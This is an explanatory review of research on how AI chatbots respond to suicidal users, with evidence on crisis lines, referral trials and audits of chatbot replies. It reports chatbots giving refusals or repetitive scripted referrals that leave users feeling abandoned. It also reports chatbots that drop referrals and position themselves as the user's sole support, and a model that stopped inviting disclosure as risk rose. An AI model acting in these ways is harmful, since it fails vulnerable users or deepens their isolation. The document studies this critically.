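The man who felt he was losing a friend later came to think ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and he wished he had listened sooner. This is only one person's hindsight, and he pointed out that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Still, his change of mind suggests that a user's feelings in the first few minutes are a poor way to judge a referral.

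Other referrals and suggestions still felt useless because they took no account of the person receiving them. The man who had mentioned his drinking said he already knew he could see a doctor, and found it infantilising to be told so. Suggestions to take a walk outside put off the woman with a disability. She was also reluctant to use 988 because she feared that a crisis line might track her location or send the police.

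Some users accepted that the system had refused because it was trying to be careful, but one of them still felt that nobody could help him. Another user switched to Gemini, which she found less deep but willing to offer some guidance. A refusal can therefore send a user to another company's product instead of to a person, and the first company would have no way of knowing.

The professionals noticed that nothing in these accounts resembled an attempt to repair trust. One described clients who feel betrayed when a therapist reports that they are suicidal, and who say they will never confide in the therapist again. The therapist can at least try to rebuild trust over the following sessions. Another professional thought a chatbot could ask whether the user had called any of the services it listed, relying on the user's wish not to disappoint it. This might work for some people, but a user who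 already feels like a burden could just as easily say she had called when she hadn't.

### Why professionals still default to referral

Even so, the professionals generally supported sending users to human care. One cited the principle of doing no harm, arguing that a chatbot should defer to a human because nobody knows how a distressed person will interpret whatever it says. Another said that, unlike a chatbot, a professional can observe the person and has the training to read their mood.

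They thought referral could hurt users. One said that a bare crisis number could feel as if the AI were hanging up, and another expected a depressed user to conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. They still preferred referral because they thought letting a chatbot handle a crisis was riskier.

The argument for referring users because they might misread a chatbot's reply is weaker than it seems, since the professional who made it conceded that users might misread any reply, including a referral. The risk of misreading therefore favours referral only if a misread referral does less harm than a misread conversation. That may well be true, given what some chatbots have said to suicidal users. But each interviewee discussed only two or three refusals, based on users' descriptions, and had no safely handled conversations to compare them with.

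The argument about training and observation is better, but it is an argument for getting the user to a human, and the chatbot can keep talking while it does so. Several professionals seemed to want this. One would have the chatbot ask whether the user was more likely to use 988 or Crisis Text Line, since making even a small choice reminds people that they have some control. Another compared the chatbot's role to triage. (The researchers had shown every interviewee six design recommendations, so some of the agreement on what chatbots should do may reflect the prompts.)

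Clinicians in Hong Kong took a similar view while helping to design a chatbot for people with depression. According to *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, they regarded automatic safety measures as non-negotiable but objected that current systems work as a "binary interrupt", switching abruptly from conversation to crisis resources. A clinician uses a person's history and how they look and sound to decide, from moment to moment, whether to escalate or stay with their distress. Some participants who had lived with depression agreed that the interruptions were appropriate for managing risk, but said the interruptions came when more empathy might have done more good.

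Tang and colleagues worry that laws such as California's SB 243 will encourage standard replies that are easy to defend. The professionals' support for referral would not justify such replies, since most of their suggestions involve adapting the referral to the user.

### People who turned to AI in a crisis

People describe whole conversations more favourably than refusals. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people about their most memorable use of AI in a crisis, and 42 (79.2%) were satisfied with it. Most had used ChatGPT. The researchers recruited the respondents in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit organisation.

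About 40% of respondents had turned to AI after something went wrong with another person, such as a bereavement, an infidelity or a family row. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend who was also the problem, so advice to contact somebody close would have sent them back to him. Around a third feared that other people would judge them, and a similar share had no professional or friend available at the time. Another respondent called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" until they could ring their therapist in the morning.

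However, the satisfaction figure is weak evidence of how satisfied suicidal users were, because all four respondents who had been in active suicidal ideation could be among the 11 who were not satisfied.

One respondent who was in a crisis became frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. They did not call, and went to sleep. About 16% of the sample went to sleep after their conversation, which Ajmani and colleagues treat as a sign that any immediate danger had eased. That reading is generous, because a person may sleep because they feel calmer or because they have given up on getting help. The survey collected no transcripts and did not follow people up, so researchers can't tell from it which happened.

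Tang and colleagues write that refusal-like replies could leave vulnerable users feeling abandoned or invalidated. As evidence, they cite two earlier studies of people's experiences with chatbots, by Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) and by Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025). In both studies, refusals were one problem among many, and the chatbots are now long out of date. Ni and Yang quote users from earlier research who found refusals "arbitrary" and said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy".

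*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review of 27 studies, cites a study by Collins et al. in which safeguards harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. But 21 of the 27 studies reported that chatbots were poor at detecting a crisis, which is the opposite failure. A company that responded only to complaints about refusals could make that problem worse.

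Jina Suh, a researcher who has worked at Microsoft and the University of Washington, co-wrote the Chandra, Ajmani and Tang studies, so these reports are not entirely independent. The Hong Kong project appears to be separate, which makes its similar findings more valuable.

### What volunteers' memories can show

Forum posts are the easiest evidence to find, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and news sites for reports of chatbots refusing people who wanted mental health support. Only 18 of the 2,791 results were relevant. Most of the Reddit posts about being refused were about therapists, crisis services and other human providers. The posts show little more than that the complaint exists. They don't show that refusals by chatbots are rare, because many users would not describe them as refusals.

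Surveys and interviews give more detail but share the problem that participants may not represent all users. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 users receive a crisis referral and 1,000 of them feel rejected. If one in 20 of the rejected users and one in 500 of the others volunteer for a study, it gets 50 rejected users and 18 others. About 74% of the volunteers would then describe rejection, although only 10% of all the users felt it.

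The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because Ajmani and colleagues' respondents were willing to spend about 45 minutes writing about their use of AI for a $50 gift card. People who gave up on chatbots after one bad reply may have been less interested in taking part, and anyone who had died could not be included. So neither the 79.2% who were satisfied nor the 13 of 32 users who had met a refusal is an estimate for users in general.

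People also misremember replies. They may recall a reply as colder than it was if they are still angry, or as wiser if they have recovered. The man who came to approve of his referral gave two sincere accounts of the same event, and a researcher who had interviewed him earlier would have recorded only the angry one.

This evidence shows that some users feel rejected, ashamed or misunderstood when a chatbot refuses them, since a handful of credible accounts is enough to establish that. It can't show how many users feel this way, or whether refusals raise the risk of suicide. People who disclose suicidal thoughts are already at higher risk, so a researcher would need to compare what happened to users who were refused with what happened to similar users who received a different reply.

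### Experiments that vary the wording

Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researcher decides who sees which reply. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each judge eight chatbot replies. Participants read a request, such as one for classic jokes, and a harmless or malicious reason for making it. They then saw one of five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of a related topic, a vague and general answer, or full compliance.

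Participants rated flat refusals worst, and explanations and redirections somewhat better. Among the replies that held something back, they preferred the vague answer, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The reason behind the request affected ratings far less than whether the reply matched what the participant expected.

This seems to contradict the user who preferred hard refusals, since a vague answer is an unstated refusal. One possible explanation is that participants saw each kind of refusal only once, whereas she had seen them many times and had learned to recognise the stock phrases. Users who respond well to a vague answer at first may come to dislike it over months of use.

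Wester and colleagues (2024) found that brief refusals without a reason were especially frustrating, but some evidence suggests that even a good reason loses its effect when people keep hearing it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people an AI system's responses to 18 questions each. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions, and it either explained its refusals or did not. When it refused two questions, explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the increase was from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

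These were refusals to answer factual questions because the system lacked good information. None of the participants had told it anything painful, so the exact figures don't apply to a crisis. The participants in Zheng's experiment were also playing a role, so they had nothing at stake. Both experiments measured opinions of a reply, not what people did next.

Two studies give reason to be careful about using satisfaction as a measure of safety. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone with a malicious purpose. A suicidal user could therefore be very satisfied with a reply that put her in danger. A company that adjusted its chatbot to please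 such users would remove some necessary refusals along with some needless ones.

### Comparing users with and without suicidal thoughts

In the November 2026 survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, about half of the respondents had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. They reported more harmful replies, more reliance on the chatbot and more shame about using it than the other respondents did, though the differences were mostly small to moderate. How often people used chatbots was unrelated to their exposure to harmful replies, so more frequent use does not explain why this group reported more of them.

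The survey also suggests that users may welcome a referral to support but resent the scripted replies that come with it. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of respondents at some point, and a large majority of these people thought chatbots should do so. Nearly as many respondents had received generic or repetitive replies, but 64% of them thought chatbots should not reply that way. One respondent complained that the chatbot gave the same answers as before instead of picking up where they had left off.

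Respondents also rated seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot's replies. Honesty about its uncertainty and limits came first, and 88% called it very or extremely important. Emotional warmth came last, though it still scored 3.99 out of 5. These ratings give some support to the user who preferred a plain refusal to a disguised one, and they count against the vague answers that did well in the experiment. A chatbot could openly tell the woman with the landlord's letter that it can't keep her safe by itself, and then keep talking to her.

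This comparison is between kinds of people rather than kinds of reply, so it cannot show how a refusal affects a suicidal user. It does show how much such users want from these conversations. Of the 107 respondents who said it was very or extremely important to them that AI helped them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 65 said it did so often or almost every time. The other 42 got that help less often, but it is unclear from the survey whether the chatbot refused to talk to them or responded badly.

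## Whether crisis referrals lead people to help

When a chatbot gives a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, she benefits only if she uses it and the person who answers can help her. The referral might also do harm, for instance if she calls and the police come, or if fear of the police makes her say less. Each of these possibilities needs separate evidence. A crisis line could help almost everyone who calls and still do little for the users who see its number, if few of them call.

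### What callers say about crisis lines

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had called the US Lifeline while suicidal in 2020 and 2021, before it moved to the number 988. About half had attempted suicide before, and about 42% had wanted to die more than they wanted to live. An average of 13 days after the call, 97.7% said it had helped them and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. Three people said it had made things a little worse.

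By the time of the interview, however, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again. In an earlier study from 2007, which Gould and colleagues summarise, callers rated their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain at the start and end of the call. All three fell during the call. Hopelessness and pain kept falling over the following weeks, but intent to die did not.

None of these callers had a comparison group. A suicidal crisis often eases by itself, so some people may have credited the call with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Counsellors also chose whom to invite to the 2025 study, and they left out callers who had needed emergency services, who might have been the least happy with how the call ended. Older research has the same weakness. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review of studies from 1990 to May 2018, accepted studies with no comparison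 group. A randomised trial would be unethical because it would have to leave some suicidal callers without an answer.

Someone already typing to a chatbot may prefer to type to a counsellor. Gould and colleagues report that two thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end. These figures are lower than those for phone calls, but chat users filled in an automated survey, and people may give more polite answers to an interviewer.

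In the interviews, callers who felt that the counsellor had connected with them, worked on their problems with them and discussed their safety were less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. About half the callers had been referred to mental health services during the call, but this was unrelated to any of the outcomes. People who recovered may remember their counsellor more kindly, so the ratings are weak evidence that the counsellor's approach caused the improvement. Still, the interviews don't support the idea that the referral is what makes a crisis conversation helpful.

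### Suicide deaths since the launch of 988

In July 2022, 988 replaced a ten-digit number, and the service's funding increased greatly. It now receives more than 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month, over twice as many as before the launch, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

A research letter in *JAMA* in April 2026 compared suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 after the launch of the 988 Lifeline with a projection from earlier trends. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 people in this age group died by suicide between the launch and the end of 2024, compared with a projected 39,901. The gap was 18.2% in the ten states where answered calls rose most and 10.6% in the ten where they rose least. There was no similar fall among young people in England, which had made no similar change to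 its crisis lines.

This is encouraging, but 988 probably accounts for only part of the fall. Calls rose by 146% in the first group of states and by 24% in the other. A straight line through those two points implies a fall of about 9% in a state where calls had not risen, so most of the drop may have had other causes. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two points, and the first extra calls may do the most good. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, mental health policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer says that states with high uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. In Harvard's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), the letter's first author, Vishal Patel, says the possible effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages together.

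Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, found that new funding for the 988 hotline had no detectable effect on suicide deaths. They compared states by how many calls had gone unanswered in-state before 988, since states with more unanswered calls had more to gain from the funding. Those states began answering more of their calls, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest reductions in suicide deaths in the short run.

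This design deals better with Ueda-Ballmer's objection, because the researchers sorted states by an earlier shortage rather than by how readily people used the new number. But its scope is narrower. Calls that a state's own centres don't answer go to a national backup centre, so the study partly compares local counsellors with distant ones. It would also miss any benefit the new number brought equally to every state. Crisis lines may therefore save lives even if adding local capacity alone saves few more.

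### How many people use a number they are shown

*Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people about using AI in a crisis and found that 52.8% had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to contact one. A chatbot's referral therefore goes largely to people who have not chosen this kind of help before.

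The best counts of what people do after seeing a referral come from search engines. For *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023), Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues paid for an advertisement that appeared when people in the United States searched for terms related to suicide. It led to a simple page with a link to the national hotline. Over 16 days in 2019, Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and called the hotline from the page 101 times, or about 40 clicks and 6 calls per 1,000 showings.

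This low figure needs careful interpretation, because one person may have seen the advertisement several times, and anyone who noted the number and rang later would not be counted. Google often shows its own hotline banner above such results, so the callers may have been people who had ignored the banner or never got one. The study also had no comparison group that didn't see the advertisement, so it can't show how many of the 101 would have called anyway. Its second part, in Australia, randomised people, but only between a general web page and pages tailored to their age. Tailoring did not help, and the general page did better among people whose searches were less explicit.

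Wording makes some difference. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) compared Australian advertisements that mentioned suicide with similar ones that didn't. Among people whose searches were openly suicidal, mentioning suicide raised the share who went on to use the linked page from 1.1% to 2.1%. Among people who searched for things like loneliness or debt, it lowered the share from 1.1% to 0.6%. The two campaigns ran several months apart, so something else may have changed too. But the woman with the landlord's letter, who wrote that she no longer saw the point of being alive, might scroll past a banner about suicide because she doesn't think it is meant for her. A chatbot can ask her what she meant before choosing how to describe the service.

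### Adding help with barriers: the Koko trial

Koko is a peer-support app whose users post about their troubles and reply to one another. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports an experiment with the app. The experiment is closer to what a chatbot could do than any search advertisement is.

Over six weeks in 2017, classifiers and human moderators identified 1,580 users of the app whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The app had already split its users at random into two groups, and the 805 in one group received only the list. The app also asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely".

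The app then asked the reluctant users what was stopping them, and they could give more than one reason. The most common, at 53.1%, was that they just wanted to chat, while 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals and 13.7% had no phone. When a user tapped on a reason, the app acknowledged the worry and corrected any misconception in two or three sentences.

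Five hours after showing the list, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among the 652 who answered, 48.9% of those given the extra help said yes, compared with 39.8% of those given only the list. The table shows these results per 1,000 people.

| People per 1,000 who reported using a service | List only | List plus help with barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis service, assuming that people who didn't answer used none | 161 | 205 |
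| Any crisis service, among people who answered | 398 | 489 |
| Crisis text line, among people who answered | 144 | 185 |
| Suicide hotline, among people who answered | 46 | 52 |

The extra help therefore brought between 44 and 91 more people per 1,000 to some kind of service. Few of them seem to have phoned a suicide hotline. Reported use rose by only 6 per 1,000, which could easily be chance, although many people did not say which service they had used. For users who are already typing, a text line may be more useful to offer first.

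The trial relied on users' own reports of what they had done, and nearly 59% never answered. It also had a potential conflict of interest, because Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko. The results don't show which part of the process worked. People who explored more barriers were no more likely to use a service than those who explored fewer, so asking people how likely they were to seek help may have mattered as much as the information.

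Among users who had said they were not likely to use a service, 43.3% later reported that they had. A user's first "no" does not reliably predict what she will do by the next morning, so a chatbot that treats it as final may be giving up too early.

### A Dutch trial that found no immediate gain

About 3,800 people each month complete an anonymous self-test on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Around 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried to raise that figure with a method modelled on Koko's.

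Researchers recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they were not very likely to contact a helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance. Half then read general advice, and the other half read a message tailored to their reason, with quotes from counsellors and from somebody who had sought help. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored message used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those with the general advice, a difference well within chance. People who read the tailored message said they were somewhat more likely to contact the helpline later, but nobody could check whether they did, because the service is anonymous.

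The result fits a pattern that *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* describes in its introduction, in which efforts to encourage help-seeking improve people's attitudes but on average don't change what they do. It is also a reason not to assume that the Koko result will hold elsewhere.

Some of this may be because Koko asked only one group what was holding them back, whereas the Dutch researchers asked both. About a third of each Dutch group then used the link, far more than the usual share of visitors who reach the contact page. The comparison is rough because these were volunteers who had to choose between a button marked "helpline" and one marked "exit". But it is possible that being asked about the obstacle helps more than reading a well-written reply to it. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith,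 Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tool for promoting 988, but it was a usability study and could not settle the question.

The most common obstacle to getting help in the Dutch trial was people's belief that their problems were not serious enough, even though all of them had severe suicidal thoughts. Giving them a phone number does not correct that belief, and a standard message that reserves the number for emergencies could strengthen it.

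### Why people in danger refuse help

Psychologists use the term help negation for the tendency of people with more severe suicidal thoughts to refuse or avoid help. One explanation, described by Jaroszewski and colleagues, is that suicidal thoughts and the distress they bring interfere with problem-solving. A hopeless person expects a call to achieve nothing, and someone avoiding painful feelings will avoid a stranger who asks about them. On this account, refusing a crisis line number can be a symptom of the crisis, and a chatbot should not treat it as a considered decision.

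The evidence is mixed on whether people at higher risk are less likely to use online referrals. In the 2023 study of search advertisements, Australians with openly suicidal searches clicked least often, at 3.5%, compared with 5.1% of those with milder searches and 6.3% of those already looking for help. But in the Koko trial, users at high risk were no less likely than others to say they would use a service. In the Dutch trial, the severity of people's suicidal thoughts made no difference to whether they used the link, but everyone in the trial had severe thoughts to begin with, so a difference would be hard to detect. Among people who phoned for help, many of the Lifeline callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed had been close to acting on their suicidal thoughts.

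Help negation is a tendency with many exceptions, but it is evidence against the common assumption that a person in real danger will recognise the danger and call a crisis line. Someone judging a chatbot should expect at least some of the users who most need a crisis line to turn it down.

### Police, location tracking and hospital

In most cases, a crisis counsellor only talks. If the counsellor believes that a caller's life is in immediate danger and the caller won't agree to a plan, the counsellor can ask emergency services to find them, and police may come. The caller may then end up in hospital against their will.

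Koko told its users that these "active rescues" happen in less than 1% of cases. The federal agency that funds 988 has said that fewer than 2% of calls need emergency services. Scientific American also mentions a 2024 white paper that found involuntary rescues to be rare. But 988 has received 15.8 million calls since its launch, so even a 1% rate would mean 158,000 rescues, enough for many people to know someone who had one.

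An average dispatch rate can also mislead the person who most needs an honest answer. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people call a crisis line and counsellors send emergency services to nine of them, all among the 50 callers in the greatest danger. The overall rate is 0.9%, but the rate for those 50 is 18%. Although the overall figure is accurate, a chatbot that used it to tell a user in immediate danger that dispatch almost never happens would lead her to underestimate her own chance of it.

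Worries about being located also have some basis. KFF reports that 988 now routes people to the nearest centre, with measures to protect their privacy. Routing someone to a nearby centre takes much less information than finding their home, but a frightened caller may not know that.

Fear of these outcomes is common. Some Koko users did not want police involved, and Jaroszewski and colleagues cite research in which about 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. Some users studied by Tang and colleagues and by Varadarajan and colleagues had similar fears about crisis lines or professionals. Studies of callers leave out people who are too afraid to call, so nobody knows how many there are, or how many people are less than truthful with a chatbot for the same reason.

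A chatbot would help by explaining what happens on a call. Gould and colleagues cite an earlier study of callers in imminent danger, in which counsellors more often reduced the danger without emergency services when the caller engaged with them. The chatbot could truthfully say this, but it should add that counsellors can send help if they think someone is about to die, and it should not promise that no help will be sent.

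There is less evidence on whether giving people a crisis line number does harm in itself. None of these trials compared showing a crisis line with showing nothing. In the Koko trial, nearly three quarters of those who answered the follow-up rated their experience with the app's bot as good, and the two groups did not differ significantly. This suggests a referral doesn't necessarily make people dislike the service that gives it, at least when they can keep using it afterwards, as Koko's users could.

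### What gatekeeper training changes

Of the three steps in gatekeeper training (ask, persuade and refer), a bare crisis number covers only the last.

Wyman and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized Trial of a Gatekeeper Program for Suicide Prevention*, followed staff at 32 American schools for about a year. Staff who received the gatekeeper training knew more about suicide and felt more confident about dealing with it. They also asked students about suicide more often, but this increase came mainly from staff who already had such conversations.

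It is much harder to show that anyone at risk benefits. *School-Based Suicide Prevention Programmes* (Wasserman et al., 2015) reported a trial with about 11,000 pupils at 168 schools in ten European countries. Over the following year, schools that trained teachers as gatekeepers did not have significantly fewer suicide attempts than schools that only put up educational posters. A different programme that taught the pupils themselves about mental health and coping roughly halved the number of attempts.

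A company that trains a chatbot to follow the three steps would therefore be copying a method with little proof that it prevents suicide attempts. One reason the method falls short is that a nervous teacher can complete the course and still never ask anyone about suicide. That problem may not apply to chatbots, because developers can test whether they ask every time. But the method involves more than asking about suicide, and current chatbots rarely follow up by asking what makes it hard to seek help.

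### What a link does alone, and what follow-up adds

A link seems to work best for people who were already inclined to use it. In the Koko trial, 69% of users who had said they were very likely to use a service reported doing so, and in the Dutch trial, people who were more willing at the start were more likely to click. A one-touch link removes a real obstacle for someone who wants help and doesn't know the number, and it has almost no downside. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support, so chatbots can tell people about a service that many would not have thought of.

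Follow-up could reach some of the others. When Lifeline counsellors called suicidal people back after their first call, 80% of those interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, though again there was no comparison group. Gould and colleagues also cite a study in which emergency department patients who received a safety plan and follow-up had less suicidal behaviour and engaged more with treatment than patients who received usual care. In both cases a person made the contact, as in the trials of letters and visits after a crisis. No study has shown that follow-up by a chatbot has the same effect.

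A chatbot can at least stay in the conversation to find out whether its referral worked. If the woman says she won't call, it can ask why, offer a text line if she doesn't want to speak, and ask again later that evening. Based on the Koko figures, this might bring a few dozen more people per 1,000 to a crisis service, but based on the Dutch figures it might bring none.

Better referrals would also put more pressure on the crisis lines. Purely as an illustration, if a tenth of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week lived in the United States, and each contacted 988 once that week, the service would receive about 520,000 more contacts a month. It now handles around 700,000. In a 2025 survey that KFF cites, about three quarters of the call centres already reported staff shortages.

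## What tests show when the conversation continues

Most chatbots now immediately give a suicidal user the number of a crisis line. They differ much more in what they do after the user declines it, and a chatbot that continues the conversation can still say harmful things. Researchers have tested both by writing messages for invented users and studying the replies.

### A model that stopped inviting people to talk

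In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients at risk of suicide in written conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model the Allen Institute for AI had released that April. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026), Judd, Vaz and colleagues gave each client seven disclosures to make, one per message, such as a past suicide attempt, a feeling of hopelessness or a stressful event. The participants put each disclosure into their own words and, before sending the next, marked whether the model's reply had done each of five things: named the danger, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited the client to say more.

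Across 829 replies, the model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. It invited further discussion in only 14% of replies, and was about one-sixth as likely to do so at the seventh disclosure as at the first. When the seventh disclosure was past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, which implies a chance of about 5% if the client had disclosed this first.

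The model named the danger more often as the disclosures built up, but how often also depended on what the client disclosed. If the client's first message mentioned past self-harm, the model had an estimated 85% chance of naming the danger, but only a 27% chance if the message mentioned past suicidal thoughts. It gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, in 41% of replies.

*An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a paper mostly by researchers at Sentio University, likens the model's behaviour to saying something kind and then closing the door. The comparison is a little too strong, because clients could still type, and a reply that doesn't invite them to continue does not necessarily put them off. The cause of the behaviour is also unclear, because each message both added a new risk factor and lengthened the conversation, and the model may have been reacting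 to either. A comparison group of clients who sent seven harmless messages would have helped to separate the two.

### Seventeen chatbots after the user says no

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, by Subigya Nepal and colleagues, tested much newer models in September 2026. The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user began by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined and said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still recommended a person or service, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then sent ten messages about medieval history.

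All 17 chatbots did well at the start, recommending outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations and nearly always naming a specific service. This looks like an improvement on an older test of six models, which used the same five criteria as Judd and colleagues. Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* reports that in the older test, Grok 3 never gave a specific resource and the best model, DeepSeek, scored only 0.83 out of 1.

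The chatbots' responses diverged as soon as the user declined outside help. Nepal and colleagues counted how many times the user could say no before the chatbot stopped recommending it. The average was 9.94 out of ten for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first no in at least half of their conversations.

The table shows five of the chatbots. The first three columns of figures give the share of replies sent after the user had declined help, and the last column gives the share of conversations.

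| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

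### Repeating the referral or dropping it

If the woman with the landlord's letter told Gemini 3.7 Flash that she did not want to ring anyone, it would probably respond with an instruction to ring someone, and repeat it each time she declined. Its replies would hardly ever include a question about whether she was safe. No two of the 1,491 replies that Nepal and colleagues checked were identical, but to a user who has explained that she won't call, ten differently worded instructions to call may feel much like a script.

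Claude Opus 5.5 would keep talking to her and ask about her safety, but it would almost never urge her to contact anyone else. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, behaved similarly. In one conversation, it gave crisis numbers for two countries to a user with active suicidal thoughts. When the user preferred to keep talking, it agreed, promised to stay and asked whether they were safe, but didn't mention outside help again in that reply. A user might find this much kinder than Gemini's approach and still end the night without anyone else knowing the state she was in.

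GPT-5.6 Luna shows that a chatbot can combine these approaches. It kept recommending outside help through an average of 8.17 refusals by the user, and in nearly every reply it asked about safety and offered to continue the conversation. But it also asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the user had moved on to medieval history. Some users would welcome those questions, but others would probably leave the conversation.

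The chatbots rarely tried to find out why the user was declining help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. The Koko trial gives some reason to think the question is worth asking.

Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues ranked the 17 chatbots on both measures and found a correlation of -0.80, where -1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites. The correlation was similar (-0.74) when they looked only at the reply to the user's first no. This combination is worrying because a chatbot that becomes a confidant just as the user rejects everyone else makes it easier for her to stay isolated.

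The exact strength of the link is uncertain because an AI model, Grok 4.3, classified which replies presented the chatbot as support. In a sample of 200 replies, it put 35% in that category, while Claude Opus 5, given the same instructions, put 14.5% there. The two models' rankings of the chatbots agreed only moderately. Several of the 17 chatbots also came from the same company, so their results are not fully independent.

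The count of refusals also has a weakness. It stopped at the first reply that did not recommend outside help, and the script then moved on to the change of subject. A counsellor who used one message to ask what had happened that evening, then mentioned the crisis line again in the next, would have scored zero. Claude Opus 5.5 recommended help again in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject, so it had not necessarily stopped for good. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

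The user's level of danger had little effect on how long chatbots kept up the referral, which is harder to defend. On average, they kept it up for 1.26 more refusals when the user intended to act than when the user had a passive wish to be dead. The differences between chatbots were far larger. The level of danger had more effect after the change of subject, when chatbots recommended help again in 68% of conversations with users who intended to act, compared with 40% of those with users who had a passive wish to be dead.

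### Why two audits do not make a trend

Companies may well have changed how their models behave, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish that chatbots have become more likely to stay with suicidal users. OLMo rarely invited its clients to say more. Of the 17 chatbots tested in 2026, 14 offered to continue in at least 82.5% of their replies after the user had declined help.

OLMo is one research model, and its developer may never have trained it to stay in such conversations. OpenAI had been instructing its models not to end them since May 2024, more than a year before the therapists' sessions. The contrast could therefore reflect a difference between developers rather than a change over time. Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) audited crisis replies and concluded that safety engineering mattered more than a model's size or whether it was open.

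The users also behaved differently. In Nepal's script, the user says they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, which is close to asking for an offer to continue. The clients in Judd's study made one disclosure after another and never asked to keep talking. The two teams also counted different things. Judd's therapists looked for an invitation to discuss the risk, whereas in Nepal's study Grok 4.3 counted any assurance that the conversation could go on, including a simple statement that the chatbot was there.

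Nepal and colleagues also tested the chatbots through an API, the connection software developers use, without a system prompt. A system prompt made a large difference in Anthropic's own tests, so results without one may not apply to the companies' apps.

A better way to look for a trend is to give successive versions of the same chatbot the same script. Nepal and colleagues could do this for five pairs, and in every pair the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. Most of the change came from the two OpenAI models, whose averages fell by about half. The Claude models' averages were already close to zero, and Gemini Flash's stayed close to ten.

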